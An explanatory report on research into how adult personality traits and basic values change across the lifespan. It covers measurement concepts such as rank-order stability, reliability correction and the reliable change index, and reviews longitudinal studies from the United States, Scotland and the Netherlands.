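# How much adult values and personality change across a lifetime

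## What is measured when researchers say a person has changed

People's personalities and priorities shift during adulthood, and a few people adopt an outlook they would once have rejected. Psychologists study this mainly by giving the same people the same questionnaire years or decades apart. Anyone who acts for another person over a long time, such as a trustee, a family doctor or an AI assistant that keeps one user for life, needs to know how often such changes happen and how large they usually are, because a person's wishes at 70 may differ from their wishes at 30.

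Researchers describe personality both as stable and as changeable, sometimes using the same data. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the word "change", which covers at least four different quantities, and from measurement error, which distorts each of them differently.

### Traits and the Big Five

A personality trait is a fairly lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves across many situations. Most studies measure five broad traits, called the Big Five: openness (interest in ideas, art and the unfamiliar), conscientiousness (order, diligence and self-control), extraversion (sociability, energy and assertiveness), agreeableness (consideration for others and trust in them) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low, which many researchers score in reverse as emotional stability).

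Respondents rate how well short statements describe them. A typical statement for conscientiousness is "I get chores done right away." A person's score is the average of their answers to several such statements. The score has no natural unit, so researchers express differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the group average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one SD above the group average scores higher than about 84% of people.

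### Basic values and Schwartz's circle

Traits describe what a person is usually like, and values describe what the person thinks is worth pursuing. The two can differ, as in a disorderly man who admires order. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) treats values as beliefs about desirable goals. These beliefs carry feeling and hold across situations, and people use them to judge actions, policies and one another. Each person also ranks their values. Almost everybody cares about both safety and freedom, but when the two conflict, a person's decision depends on which matters more to them.

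Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, which he arranges in a circle with two axes.

| Pole | Values | What they emphasise | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | independent thought and action, readiness for change | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | order, self-restriction, preservation of the past | Openness to change |
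| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | one's own interests, success and dominance over others | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | the welfare and interests of others | Self-enhancement |

Hedonism, the tenth, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement and shares something with both.

The positions on the circle follow from what happens when people act on their values. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose superior asks her to do something objectionable. If she complies, she serves conformity and security, which are neighbours on the circle, and violates self-direction, which lies opposite. If she refuses, she serves self-direction and violates the other two. Schwartz points out that people can still pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different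 times.

Bardi and colleagues use this to predict how values change. Suppose that conformity and self-direction both become more important to the employee. The two values now conflict whenever she faces such a request or judges a colleague who gives in. One conflict may not change her values, but many give her a motive to let one value become less important. Neighbouring values should therefore rise and fall together over the years, while opposite values change in opposite directions. Their four longitudinal studies, conducted in several countries with different questionnaires, supported this prediction, although when one value rose, its neighbours rose only slightly.

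Experimental evidence also supports this. When Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) changed one set of values in the laboratory, compatible values gained importance and incompatible ones lost it (*Changing, priming, and acting on values*). Some evidence also suggests that inner conflict drives the process. *Value incoherence precedes value change* pooled 13 longitudinal samples with 7,126 children and adolescents, and those whose values fitted the circle poorly at the start changed more afterwards. It is unclear whether this holds for adults, since the oldest samples began at an average age of 18.

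Correlations between values can partly reflect how the scores are calculated. Researchers often subtract each person's own average from their scores to remove differences in how generously people use the answer scale. The adjusted scores have to balance out, so a high one forces others down whatever the psychology. Four equally variable scores that sum to zero have an average correlation of −.33. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* used this adjustment, and the six correlations in its data also average −.33. The data still support the circle because the two opposed pairs have the most negative correlations, −.52 between self-enhancement and self-transcendence and −.62 between openness to change and conservation, while the four neighbouring pairs range from −.12 to −.35. A rise in security on adjusted scores means that security has gained relative to the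 person's other values, and the person may care about it no more than before in absolute terms.

### Four kinds of change

The table gives two possible outcomes for five invented people who fill in the same conscientiousness questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, at ages 30 and 70.

| | At 30 | At 70, if everyone rises by 20 | At 70, if people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 | 30 |
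| Ben | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Chloe | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Dev | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Eva | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Group average | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Correlation with scores at 30 | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

*Rank-order stability* is the correlation between the scores at the two times. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps the same place relative to the others, and 0 means the earlier score doesn't help predict the later one. *Mean-level change* is the difference between the two group averages in SD units. In the first outcome, rank-order stability is perfect, but everyone's score rises by 20 points. Since the SD of the scores at 30 is 15.8, that is a mean-level change of 1.26 SD, which is very large by the standards of psychology. In the second, the average stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at mean-level change would report none, although Ben has gone up by 30 points and Dev has gone down by 30.

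Ben's rise and Dev's fall are examples of *individual change*, the difference between one person's two scores. Researchers usually report it as the percentage of people whose scores rose or fell by more than some threshold.

*Profile stability* is how far the pattern of several traits within one person stays the same. Suppose that at 30 each of the five people scores 10 points higher on openness than on conscientiousness, and 20 points higher on neuroticism than on conscientiousness. By 70, everyone's conscientiousness has risen by 20 points, neuroticism has fallen by 20 and openness hasn't changed. Ana's scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism have gone from 20, 30 and 40 to 40, 30 and 20. All five people keep their places on every trait, so rank-order stability is perfect, but the order of the traits within each person has reversed. The correlation between Ana's earlier and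 later profiles is −1. Conversely, if people trade places on conscientiousness as in the last column, and each person's other two scores shift by as much as their conscientiousness does, all five profiles keep their shape but rank-order stability is zero on every trait.

Profile correlations have a baseline above zero, because most people's profiles are somewhat alike. Few people, for instance, describe themselves as more impulsive than sociable. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared Americans' answers at about 16 with their answers 50 years later. When the researchers paired each teenager's profile with the later profile of a randomly chosen participant, the profiles correlated .25 on average, against .37 for the real pairs. When they first subtracted the typical profile from everybody's scores, the average for random pairs fell to .01, close to the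 zero expected by chance.

The profile is the natural measure for values because it shows a person's order of priorities. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) ranked nine values for each respondent in 2008 and again in 2020, then correlated the two rankings. Correlations like these, along with measures of individual change, are the most useful to Ana's trustee, who has no interest in whether Ben has overtaken her in conscientiousness. Studies, however, report rank-order stability and mean-level change far more often, and it takes a good deal of inference to get from those to a statement about individuals.

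The measures can diverge considerably. Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues tested 234 Spanish pupils at 12 and again at 15 (*An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, 2016). Rank-order stability was nearly the same for conscientiousness (.45) and openness (.49). But average conscientiousness fell by 0.81 SD, and a third of the pupils declined by more than measurement error could explain. Average openness hardly changed, and 92% of the pupils showed no change in it beyond what measurement error could produce.

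### Measurement error and the corrected correlation

People rarely answer a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice, because they misread an item, have a bad morning, or hesitate between "quite well" and "fairly well". Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that does not come from these chance errors. Researchers can estimate it by checking how strongly answers to a scale's items correlate with one another, or by repeating the test after an interval too short for real change. For the questionnaire in the 50-year study, Pozzebon, Damian and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the validity and reliability of the Project Talent Personality Inventory*, retested 38 people after two weeks. The correlations between the two tests ranged from .61 to .89, depending on the scale and on whether the score used all of its items or only those kept for a later, shorter version.

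With a reliability of .74, two rounds of testing would correlate at about .74 even if no one had changed in the slightest. Error always makes rank-order stability look lower than it is, and researchers correct for this as follows:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2)

The average observed correlation in the 50-year study was .23. If reliability is .74 on both occasions, the correction divides .23 by √(.74 × .74) = .74, which gives .31. This estimates the correlation a perfectly reliable questionnaire would have produced. Damian and colleagues reached the same average of .31 with a statistical model that handled each scale separately.

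The correction for unreliability is only as accurate as the reliability estimate it uses. A retest correlation of .74 among 38 people is compatible with a true value from about .55, which gives a corrected figure of .42, to about .86, which gives .27. The correction can also change comparisons between traits. In the Spanish study, the openness items were much less consistent with one another at age 12 (.65) than the conscientiousness items were (.86). The two traits looked equally stable before correction, but applying the formula to the published figures gives about .68 for openness and .51 for conscientiousness.

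Measurement error rarely explains all of the change in people's scores. Bardi and colleagues report that among people with no particular upheaval in their lives, value scores correlate at around .90 over a month and around .60 over two years. If the monthly correlation is used as an estimate of reliability, the two-year correlation corrected for measurement error is about .67, still well below 1.

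Which of the two figures to use depends on the purpose. The corrected correlation describes how stable people are. The uncorrected one describes how well the answers to an old questionnaire, errors included, predict the answers to a new one, which is what matters to someone who has only the old answers. Neither figure is the percentage of people who have changed; calculating that from a correlation requires further assumptions about how scores are distributed.

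### When one person's change counts as reliable

A correlation belongs to a group. To decide whether a particular person has changed, researchers compare the difference between his or her two scores with the differences that error alone would produce. A single score has a typical error of SD × √(1 − reliability). A difference between two scores contains two such errors, which gives the reliable change index:

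index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

Researchers count a person as changed when the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With a reliability of .74, the square root is √(2 × .26) = .72, so a person has to move by more than 1.96 × .72 = 1.41 SD, roughly from the middle of the population to the top 8%. For the five invented people, the threshold is 22 points. Ben and Dev pass it when people trade places. When everybody rises by 20 points, nobody passes it, so a study that reported only the index would show no reliable change even though the group's average had risen by 1.26 SD.

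Even if no one has changed, measurement error will put 5% of people past the threshold, so Damian and colleagues compared their results with an expected split of 2.5% up, 95% unchanged and 2.5% down. The chance that a person shows at least one false change grows with the number of traits measured. With ten scales whose errors are independent, about 40% of people who had not changed would show a "reliable" change on at least one.

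Missed changes are the larger problem. Someone whose true level has shifted by a full SD has only about a 28% chance of crossing the 1.4 SD threshold. Clinical researchers developed the index to judge whether a patient had improved more after therapy than chance would explain, so they made it cautious. That caution is a drawback when estimating how many people change over a lifetime, because the reported percentages leave out many people who have changed. The percentages also depend on the questionnaire's reliability. The threshold is 0.88 SD at a reliability of .90 but 1.64 SD at .65, so two studies can report quite different percentages even if their participants changed equally.

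### What self-report can miss

The formulas above account for random error but not for errors that shift a whole group's answers in the same direction, which can easily arise over several decades.

People may come to read the scale differently as they age. A teenager and a pensioner may mean different things by "tidy", so a higher score may reflect a new standard instead of new habits. Researchers check whether the items relate to one another in the same way at both ages, and whether people at the same underlying level of a trait give the same answers. This is called measurement invariance. Testing it requires the answers to individual items, which no longer existed for most of the 1960 teenagers in the 50-year study, so Damian and colleagues used a separate sample of people in their 20s and 60s. The scales passed, except for the short version of one on self-confidence. This is reassuring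 but indirect, because the young adults in that sample grew up half a century after the original teenagers.

Respondents may also compare themselves with others their own age. A woman who ran marathons at 30 and takes a daily walk at 70 can truthfully call herself "very active" both times if she is comparing herself with her peers. Such comparisons hide changes that a whole generation shares, so they mostly distort estimates of mean-level change. They affect estimates of rank-order stability much less, because the woman may well be as active relative to her peers at 70 as she was at 30.

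Changes in measurement procedure can look like changes in people. The follow-up in the 50-year study used a shortened questionnaire. Sociability appeared to rise by a third of an SD, but the rise disappeared once Damian and colleagues accounted for the difference between the two versions. A change of rater is harder to account for. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* found no significant rank-order stability over 63 years, but teachers rated the participants at 14, while the participants and people close to them provided the ratings at 77. Each characteristic was also measured with a single item, and only 171 people took part in the follow-up. Damian and colleagues suspect that the change of raters or the use of single items produced the low correlations, but the study's design leaves no way to confirm this.

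Measured change also leaves out people who never answer a second time. Of the 371 pupils whom Ibáñez and colleagues tested at 12, 137 were missing at 15, and those who remained had been more agreeable and more open at the outset. In the 50-year study, about four in ten of the original group gave usable answers at both ages. Many of the others had died or did not reply, and those who stayed had been slightly calmer, more energetic and more mature as teenagers. Statistical methods can adjust for such differences, which appear in the first round of answers, and in the 50-year study the adjustment made no meaningful difference. These methods cannot account for a later change that itself caused someone to drop out, such as dementia, severe depression or a new hostility to surveys and the institutions that run them.

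## How stable personality traits are over years and decades

William James wrote in 1890 that by the age of 30 most people's character has "set like plaster". Psychologists held some version of this view for much of the twentieth century. In 1994 Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, two of the researchers who established the five-trait model, used the phrase, with a question mark, in the title of a review of the evidence. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) write in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* that the belief survives among the public and in parts of academia. Economists, for example, often treat traits as fixed when they model people's lives over time.

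Long-running studies show that after age 30, people's rankings relative to one another change by more than measurement error would explain, and average scores shift too. Both findings contradict a literal reading of the plaster claim, but how far the claim is off depends on a person's age at the first test and the number of years until the second.

### Stability over a few years, at different ages

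Roberts and DelVecchio's *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (2000) draws on 3,217 test-retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. These correlations shrink as the time between tests grows, so the paper estimates the correlation at each age over the same interval of 6.7 years.

| Age | Rank-order stability over 6.7 years | Chance that two people keep their order |
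|---|---|---|
| Childhood | .31 | 60% |
| College years | .54 | 68% |
| 30 | .64 | 72% |
| 50 to 70 | .74 | 77% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one who scored higher on the first test also scores higher on the second. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If scores on the first test didn't predict scores on the second, the chance would be 50%.

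Measurement error accounts for some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. If a questionnaire's reliability is .80, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation from .64 to .80 for 30-year-olds and from .74 to about .93 for people in their fifties and sixties. On that assumption, 30-year-olds still change rank noticeably over six or seven years, while people in their fifties and sixties change rank very little. Traits barely change over a single year. Replication Index's *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years* (2019) reports one-year stability above .9 in the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual household survey. That figure is presumably corrected, because the short trait scales in such panels are not reliable enough to produce it from raw scores.

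In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) repeated Roberts and DelVecchio's (2000) analysis with studies published since 2005. They used 189 samples (178,503 people) for rank-order stability and 276 samples (242,542 people) for average trait levels. They also found that stability rises steeply through childhood and adolescence, but in their data it levels off in young adulthood, with little sign of further rise after 25, whereas Roberts and DelVecchio had put the plateau at about 50.

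The newer estimate deserves more weight because the older studies often had small samples, and many used questionnaires only loosely connected to the Big Five. A meta-analysis also compares different studies at different ages, so if researchers who tested 60-year-olds happened to use better questionnaires than those who tested students, stability would appear to rise with age even if it didn't. Neither estimate shows anything special happening at 30. Bleidorn and colleagues also found that broad traits are more stable than their narrower components, and that measures of maladaptive traits are less stable than measures of ordinary ones.

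It is less clear whether stability falls again in old age. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) used national panels of 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans, each with four rounds of personality questions. This avoids many of the problems of comparing unrelated studies. They calculated stability over 4, 8 and 12 years across all adult ages. In Australia, it clearly declined after age 50. The German results were more mixed but on the whole suggested a decline too.

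Changes in health accounted for the decline in stability. People in failing health are also more likely to miss later rounds of a study, and an analysis that leaves them out will underestimate how much older people's rankings on a trait change, or miss the decline altogether. For anyone who acts for an ageing person, old questionnaire answers become a worse guide at about the time when illness makes it harder to ask for new ones.

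### Average change and the maturity principle

Average trait scores also change with age. Adults tend to become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, as well as more assertive and self-confident, which are aspects of extraversion. Psychologists call this pattern the maturity principle, where "maturity" means being better able to handle relationships and social demands, not being wiser.

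Damian and colleagues describe the main earlier evidence, a meta-analysis of 92 longitudinal studies by Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006). It found that traits shifted towards maturity by a quarter to a third of an SD in some decades of life. Adding up the changes across decades gave an increase of about one SD each in conscientiousness and emotional stability between the ages of 20 and 70. These totals were extrapolations, because the studies followed people for seven years on average and nobody had checked whether gains made in one decade lasted through the next. With far more data, Bleidorn and colleagues found slightly smaller lifetime totals for traits in general, but a larger and more consistent rise in emotional stability.

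Why people mature is an open question. One hypothesis is that maturing is like puberty, driven by a genetic programme that everyone shares. Another is that people develop the qualities they need for jobs, long relationships and other adult roles by taking on those roles. Damian and colleagues point out that there is so far no molecular genetic evidence for a universal programme. They also argue that such a programme would change everyone in much the same way, which their own data contradict.

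### Fifty years in one group of Americans

Project Talent began in 1960 as a survey of more than 440,000 American high-school students. Half a century later, its staff drew a random subsample of 4,879, traced as many as they could and mailed questionnaires to 3,462 people, about 56% of whom replied. Damian and colleagues had complete personality scores for 1,795 respondents at average ages of 16 and 67. The study used self-reports both times, unlike most earlier studies of comparable length.

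The questionnaire predates the Big Five, but each of its ten scales corresponds roughly to one of the five traits. The "mature personality" scale, for instance, covers getting work done and accepting responsibility.

| Scale (nearest Big Five trait) | Corrected stability | Average change, in SD | Reliably fell | Reliably rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigor (extraversion) | .22 | 0.00 | 17% | 15% |
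| Sociability (extraversion) | .29 | +0.33 | 12% | 21% |
| Leadership (extraversion) | .32 | +0.48 | 4% | 17% |
| Calmness (emotional stability) | .32 | +1.07 | 3% | 42% |
| Self-confidence (emotional stability) | .28 | +0.67 | 10% | 37% |
| Mature personality (conscientiousness) | .43 | +1.64 | 2% | 59% |
| Tidiness (conscientiousness) | .36 | +0.73 | 10% | 38% |
| Impulsiveness (low conscientiousness) | .13 | −0.17 | 16% | 11% |
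| Social sensitivity (agreeableness) | .35 | +1.12 | 6% | 51% |
| Culture (openness) | .41 | +0.08 | 13% | 18% |

The average rank-order stability is .23, which gives two people a 57% chance of keeping their order on the measured scores. Correcting for measurement error raises the stability to .31 and the chance to 60%. The more sociable of two teenagers is therefore somewhat more likely than not to be the more sociable pensioner, but a firmer prediction would be unjustified. The uncorrected figure is close to the value of about .20 that Fraley and Roberts projected in 2005 from shorter studies.

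The average change, ignoring direction, was 0.63 standard deviations. Most of this change fit the maturity principle, with the largest gains in responsibility, consideration for others and calmness. Men and women changed in much the same way, although men gained more self-confidence and women more social sensitivity.

On a typical scale, about 40% of people changed by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. The share ranged from 21% for leadership to 61% for mature personality. On at least one scale, 98% of people changed reliably, whereas error alone would produce that result in roughly 40%. About 59% changed on four or more scales, and almost no one changed on all ten. Much of this change builds up slowly. In an eight-year study that also began with young people, 84% had changed on at least one trait.

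The average gains may be somewhat too large. The 1960 records contain only total scores, in which an unanswered item and an item scored zero look the same. Any skipped questions would have lowered the teenagers' scores and exaggerated the later rise, as Damian and colleagues acknowledge. Pozzebon and colleagues also gave the same questionnaire to a separate group of adults, and people in their sixties differed from people in their twenties by only about a quarter of an SD on average. On mature personality the gap was 0.41 SD, compared with a gain of 1.64 SD in the 50-year data (1.34 after adjusting for the shorter follow-up questionnaire). This comparison is rough because the people in their twenties had grown up in a different era. The gap could also be smaller than the gain because much of the maturing took place between 16 and the mid-twenties.

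The study's results for whole profiles bear most directly on whether someone is still recognisably the same character. The overall profile correlation was .37, but much of that comes from what people have in common. For the pattern distinctive to the individual, such as being unusually tidy for someone so impulsive, the correlation averaged only .17. It ranged from .97, for a pattern almost unchanged after 50 years, to −.80, for one close to reversed. People also became more typical, with the average correlation between a person's profile and the group's typical profile rising from .51 in adolescence to .62 in old age.

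### The Scottish study and the problem of different raters

The one study with a longer span, *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, found much lower stability. It began with 1,208 Scottish children born in 1936, whose teachers rated them in 1950 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Harris, Brett and colleagues traced the survivors, and 174 took part in the follow-up. The highest correlation across the 63 years was .12, which was not significant.

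The change of raters explains much of the apparent conflict with the American study. At 77, the participants' ratings of themselves correlated only .26 to .48 with ratings made at the same time by people who knew them well. If a teacher's view of a pupil agrees with the pupil's own view to a similar degree, and true stability is .31, as in the corrected American data, then the expected correlation between a teacher's rating at 14 and a self-rating at 77 is the product of the two, or only .08 to .15. A study with so few participants cannot distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. The 95% confidence interval around the .12 ran from −.03 to .27.

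The teachers were also rating something slightly different from what the participants rated at 77. Their ratings of a child's dependability correlated nearly .4 with the child's intelligence test scores, so cleverness probably influenced them. At 77, the participants rated themselves against other people of about their own age. When Harris and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for a general bias in each group of raters, the estimate was .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness. These are much closer to the American figures, but the margins of error are wide, and the researchers warn that the model's assumptions make it more likely to find stability. The other four characteristics still showed no clear stability.

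Research in Hawaii also shows how much the results depend on the rater. Teachers there rated children aged 6 to 12, and 799 of the children rated themselves about 40 years later. The correlations between the two sets of ratings ranged from zero for neuroticism to .29 for extraversion. When researchers replaced the self-reports with interviewers' ratings of the same adults, the correlation rose from .08 to .19 for agreeableness and from .16 to .24 for openness. The Scottish data therefore don't rule out the modest stability that the American study found, but they are too weak to confirm it.

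### Average change from 15 to 90

Few studies can follow one group of people through most of a lifetime. Wright and colleagues instead combined eight panel studies from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 participants. They estimated the average score at every age from 15 to 90, using a model that separates the effects of ageing from those of survey year and generation. No participant supplied data for the whole span, so the results combine data from many people over shorter, overlapping age ranges.

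Net change in a trait is its average at age 90 minus its average at age 15. Cumulative change adds up the size of every year-to-year change, whether up or down. A hiker who climbs 300 metres and then descends 200 has a net change of 100 metres and a cumulative change of 500.

| Characteristic | Net change from 15 to 90, in SD | Cumulative change, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
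| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.51 | 1.38 |
| Self-esteem | +0.22 | 1.43 |
| Importance of religion | +0.35 | 0.97 |
| Limits on activity due to health | +1.99 | 2.20 |

The rises in conscientiousness and agreeableness and the fall in neuroticism fit the maturity principle. The total changes are well under one standard deviation, perhaps partly because they are measured to age 90 rather than 70, so any late-life reversals offset earlier changes. The largest trait changes are unrelated to maturity. People are considerably less outgoing at 90 than at 15, and less open to new ideas and experiences.

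The cumulative figures need more caution than the net ones. Random errors in the yearly averages can cancel out in a net figure, but they add up in a cumulative figure because it ignores the direction of change. If a trait's true average never moved, and each year's estimate had an independent random error of just 0.01 SD, the cumulative total over 75 years would be about 0.85 SD. The errors in real panels are not independent, because many of the same people answer in successive years, so this calculation shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. Net change is the safer basis for conclusions about how much old and young people differ.

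Spread over a lifetime, these changes are slow. Conscientiousness rises by a net 0.006 SD a year, or 0.08 SD over 12 years, and even extraversion falls by only 0.13 SD in that time. This helps to reconcile the composite life with Replication Index, which reports no significant personality change in the German panel over 12 years, because the average change in adults over that period may be too small for a survey to detect.

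Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans to rate how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between ages 15 and 90, from 0 (no change at all) to 11 (a lot). All five personality traits were among the seven characteristics rated most stable, with extraversion lowest at an average of 4.6. The other two were how often people volunteer and how often they go to church. Respondents were right about churchgoing, which has the same average at 90 as at 15. Their ratings matched the actual net changes fairly well, with a correlation of .59. However, they underestimated how much all five traits change relative to the other characteristics, and they tended to overestimate changes in things like self-esteem.

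The survey does not show that people underestimate trait change in absolute terms, because a rating of 5 out of 11 doesn't correspond to any number of standard deviations. It also covered only averages and left out beliefs about rank order. Someone who says that a friend hasn't changed since school, for example, may well mean that she is still more outgoing than the rest of the group.

Wright and colleagues themselves point out that averages also leave out how far individuals diverge from the general trend. In Project Talent, for example, average vigor was exactly the same at 67 as at 16, yet about a third of the participants had changed reliably, with slightly more falling than rising. A trustee therefore can't assume from the average that a particular client's energy will stay the same.

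### Change that begins in adulthood

The longest studies mostly start with children or teenagers, whose personalities are still forming, so their results combine the changes of growing up with changes during adulthood. Someone who begins to act on behalf of a 40-year-old needs to know only about changes during adulthood.

Harris and colleagues review two long studies that started later in life. One followed Harvard alumni from about age 22 to about 67. In the other, 281 middle-aged men took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical personality questionnaire, in 1947, and 99 of the survivors took it again in 1977, at an average age of 77.

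| Study | Age at first test | Years between tests | Correlations, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 6–12 | about 40 | .00 to .29 |
| Scotland | 14 | 63 | none above .12 |
| Project Talent | 16 | 50 | .09 to .34 |
| Harvard alumni | 22 | about 45 | .19 to .38 |
| Middle-aged men | about 47 | 30 | .28 to .74 |

Only the middle-aged men were clearly more stable, but they also had the shortest interval between tests, so the effects of age and elapsed time are hard to separate. The 99 who answered again were healthy enough in their late seventies to fill in a long questionnaire, and if Seifert and colleagues are right about health, such a group will look more stable than its generation as a whole. The Harvard results suggest that adolescence does not explain all of the change. These men were adults at the first test, yet their correlations for neuroticism (.20) and extraversion (.19)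 were no higher than those of the Project Talent teenagers.

Shorter studies separate the age groups more clearly. Damian and colleagues cite two that measured the distinctive part of people's personality profiles. Among 565 college students, it correlated .61 on average from one year to the next. Among 805 pairs of twins in their mid-thirties to mid-forties, it correlated .76 over five years, so the older group changed less even though it had five times as long to change.

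The evidence therefore suggests that how long a personality score stays informative depends on the person's age when first tested. Scores from age 16 or 22 are only slightly better than a guess at where the person stands four or five decades later. Scores from middle age remain informative for much longer, though how informative depends heavily on the characteristic. Over the same 30 years, one of the men's scales correlated .74 and another only .28.

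## How stable basic values are in adulthood

In surveys across many countries, older people attach more importance than younger people to security, tradition and the welfare of others, and less to excitement and personal success. Researchers disagree about why. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) traces one explanation to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued in 1977 that people form their values while growing up and largely keep them. On this view, a society's values change because younger generations, raised in different conditions, replace older ones. Many developmental psychologists think instead that people's values keep changing as they take on new roles at work and in the family.

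If Inglehart is right, a 30-year-old who ranks excitement above security will probably still do so at 70, whereas if the psychologists are right, her priorities will have moved towards those of today's 70-year-olds.

A single survey cannot show how stable values are in adulthood, because differences between age groups may also be differences between generations. Everyone who was 60 in 2008, for example, was born around 1948. Following the same people over time shows whether their values change, but not whether ageing or historical events caused the change, because people grow older as they live through those events. Age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, so researchers can statistically separate the effects of ageing, generation and events only by making a further assumption.

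### Twelve years in the Dutch panel

Leijen and colleagues used the LISS panel, an internet survey of Dutch households drawn at random from the population register. They selected the 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 in 2008, who answered the value questions in all seven rounds between 2008 and 2020. They scored each person on nine of Schwartz's ten values, relative to that person's own average. The questionnaire did not cover the tenth value, tradition.

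Rank-order stability averaged .53 between neighbouring rounds, which were one to three years apart, and .44 over the full 12 years. A correlation of .44 means that if one person scores higher than another on a value at the start, there is about a 65% chance that they will still score higher 12 years later. Power was the least stable value (.38) and self-direction the most stable (.48).

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appears within the first year. The correlations average .54 over the one-year gaps and .53 over the three-year gaps. If real change caused most of the one-year shortfall, the three-year figure would be far lower, so measurement error and short-lived fluctuation must account for most of it. Using the one-year correlation as an estimate of reliability gives a corrected 12-year correlation of about .82, which is slightly too high because some real change happens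 even in a year. Estimating reliability from how well the items of each scale correlate with one another gives an average of .69 and a corrected correlation of only about .65, because this method counts passing moods as real change. The true figure probably lies between the two.

Profile stability varied widely from person to person.

| Generation (born) | People | Average age in 2008 | Mean profile stability | Median | A quarter fell below | Rank-order stability |
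|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation (1925–1945) | 285 | 68 | .62 | .73 | .52 | .40 |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 865 | 54 | .64 | .72 | .52 | .47 |
| Generation X (1965–1979) | 343 | 37 | .56 | .66 | .40 | .43 |
| Millennials (1980–1992) | 106 | 21 | .48 | .51 | .29 | .34 |
| Everyone | 1,599 | 50 | .61 | .70 | .47 | .44 |

With nine values to rank, a correlation of .70 means that a typical value has moved about two places. At .47 it has moved two to three places, compared with three to four if the later ranking were random. At the extremes, one person kept the same order and another almost reversed it (−.97).

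Measurement error lowers these figures, and the ranking of values that most people share (benevolence first on average, stimulation last) raises them. When *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) removed this shared ranking, average profile stability among adolescents fell from .66 to .45. Leijen and colleagues did not remove it, and their Dutch figures would presumably fall as well if they had.

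Average scores changed most among Millennials, who came to place more importance on benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less on stimulation and power. Generation X and the baby boomers showed smaller changes in the same directions, except on benevolence, and the oldest generation hardly changed. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change significantly in any generation.

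The measures are the study's main weakness. The panel used a questionnaire by Milton Rokeach, a predecessor of Schwartz, and Leijen and colleagues matched its items to Schwartz's values as closely as they could. The two values that declined most, stimulation and power, were also measured with the fewest items. Each had only one, "an exciting life" for stimulation and "social recognition" for power.

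The analysis also includes only 24% of the 6,700 people who answered the value questions in 2008. They were on average nearly four years older than the original group and slightly better educated. The figures for Millennials come from just 106 people, so a correlation of .34 for a single value is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .16 to .50.

### Generation or age

Leijen and colleagues conclude that younger and older adults differ in their values mainly because they belong to different generations, though individuals also change somewhat, mostly when young. This conclusion can be checked against their growth curves, which estimate each generation's starting point and yearly change. If ageing explains the gap between two generations, the younger one should approach the older one's earlier position as it reaches a similar age. The table applies the published coefficients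 to women without higher education, the group for whom the model needs no further adjustment.

| Value | Millennials in 2008 (about 21) | Millennials in 2020 (about 33) | Generation X in 2008 (about 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Self-direction | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Stimulation | −0.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| Security | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Hedonism | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

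Over 12 years, the Millennials closed most or all of the gap with Generation X on four of the five values. By their early thirties, they valued stimulation about as little as Generation X had at 37, and security at least as much. The exception was hedonism, which Millennials valued more than Generation X at the outset and showed no sign of valuing less over time. Similarly, by 2020 Generation X valued stimulation as little as the baby boomers had in 2008, but still valued hedonism much more.

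This pattern suggests that ageing matters more than Leijen and colleagues allow, although national events could also have produced part of it. The 12 years began with a financial crisis and ended with the start of a pandemic, either of which might make people care more about security. The oldest generation lived through the same events but showed no significant rise in how much they valued security. That is evidence against a shift that affected everyone equally, but older people may react less to such events.

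Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same panel and attributed most differences in values between younger and older people to age rather than generation. They included 10,860 people between 25 and 70, many of whom had joined after 2008, so the data contain people of the same age from different generations. They left out the pandemic year and adjusted for unemployment and economic growth. They found few clear generational differences apart from hedonism, which older generations valued less.

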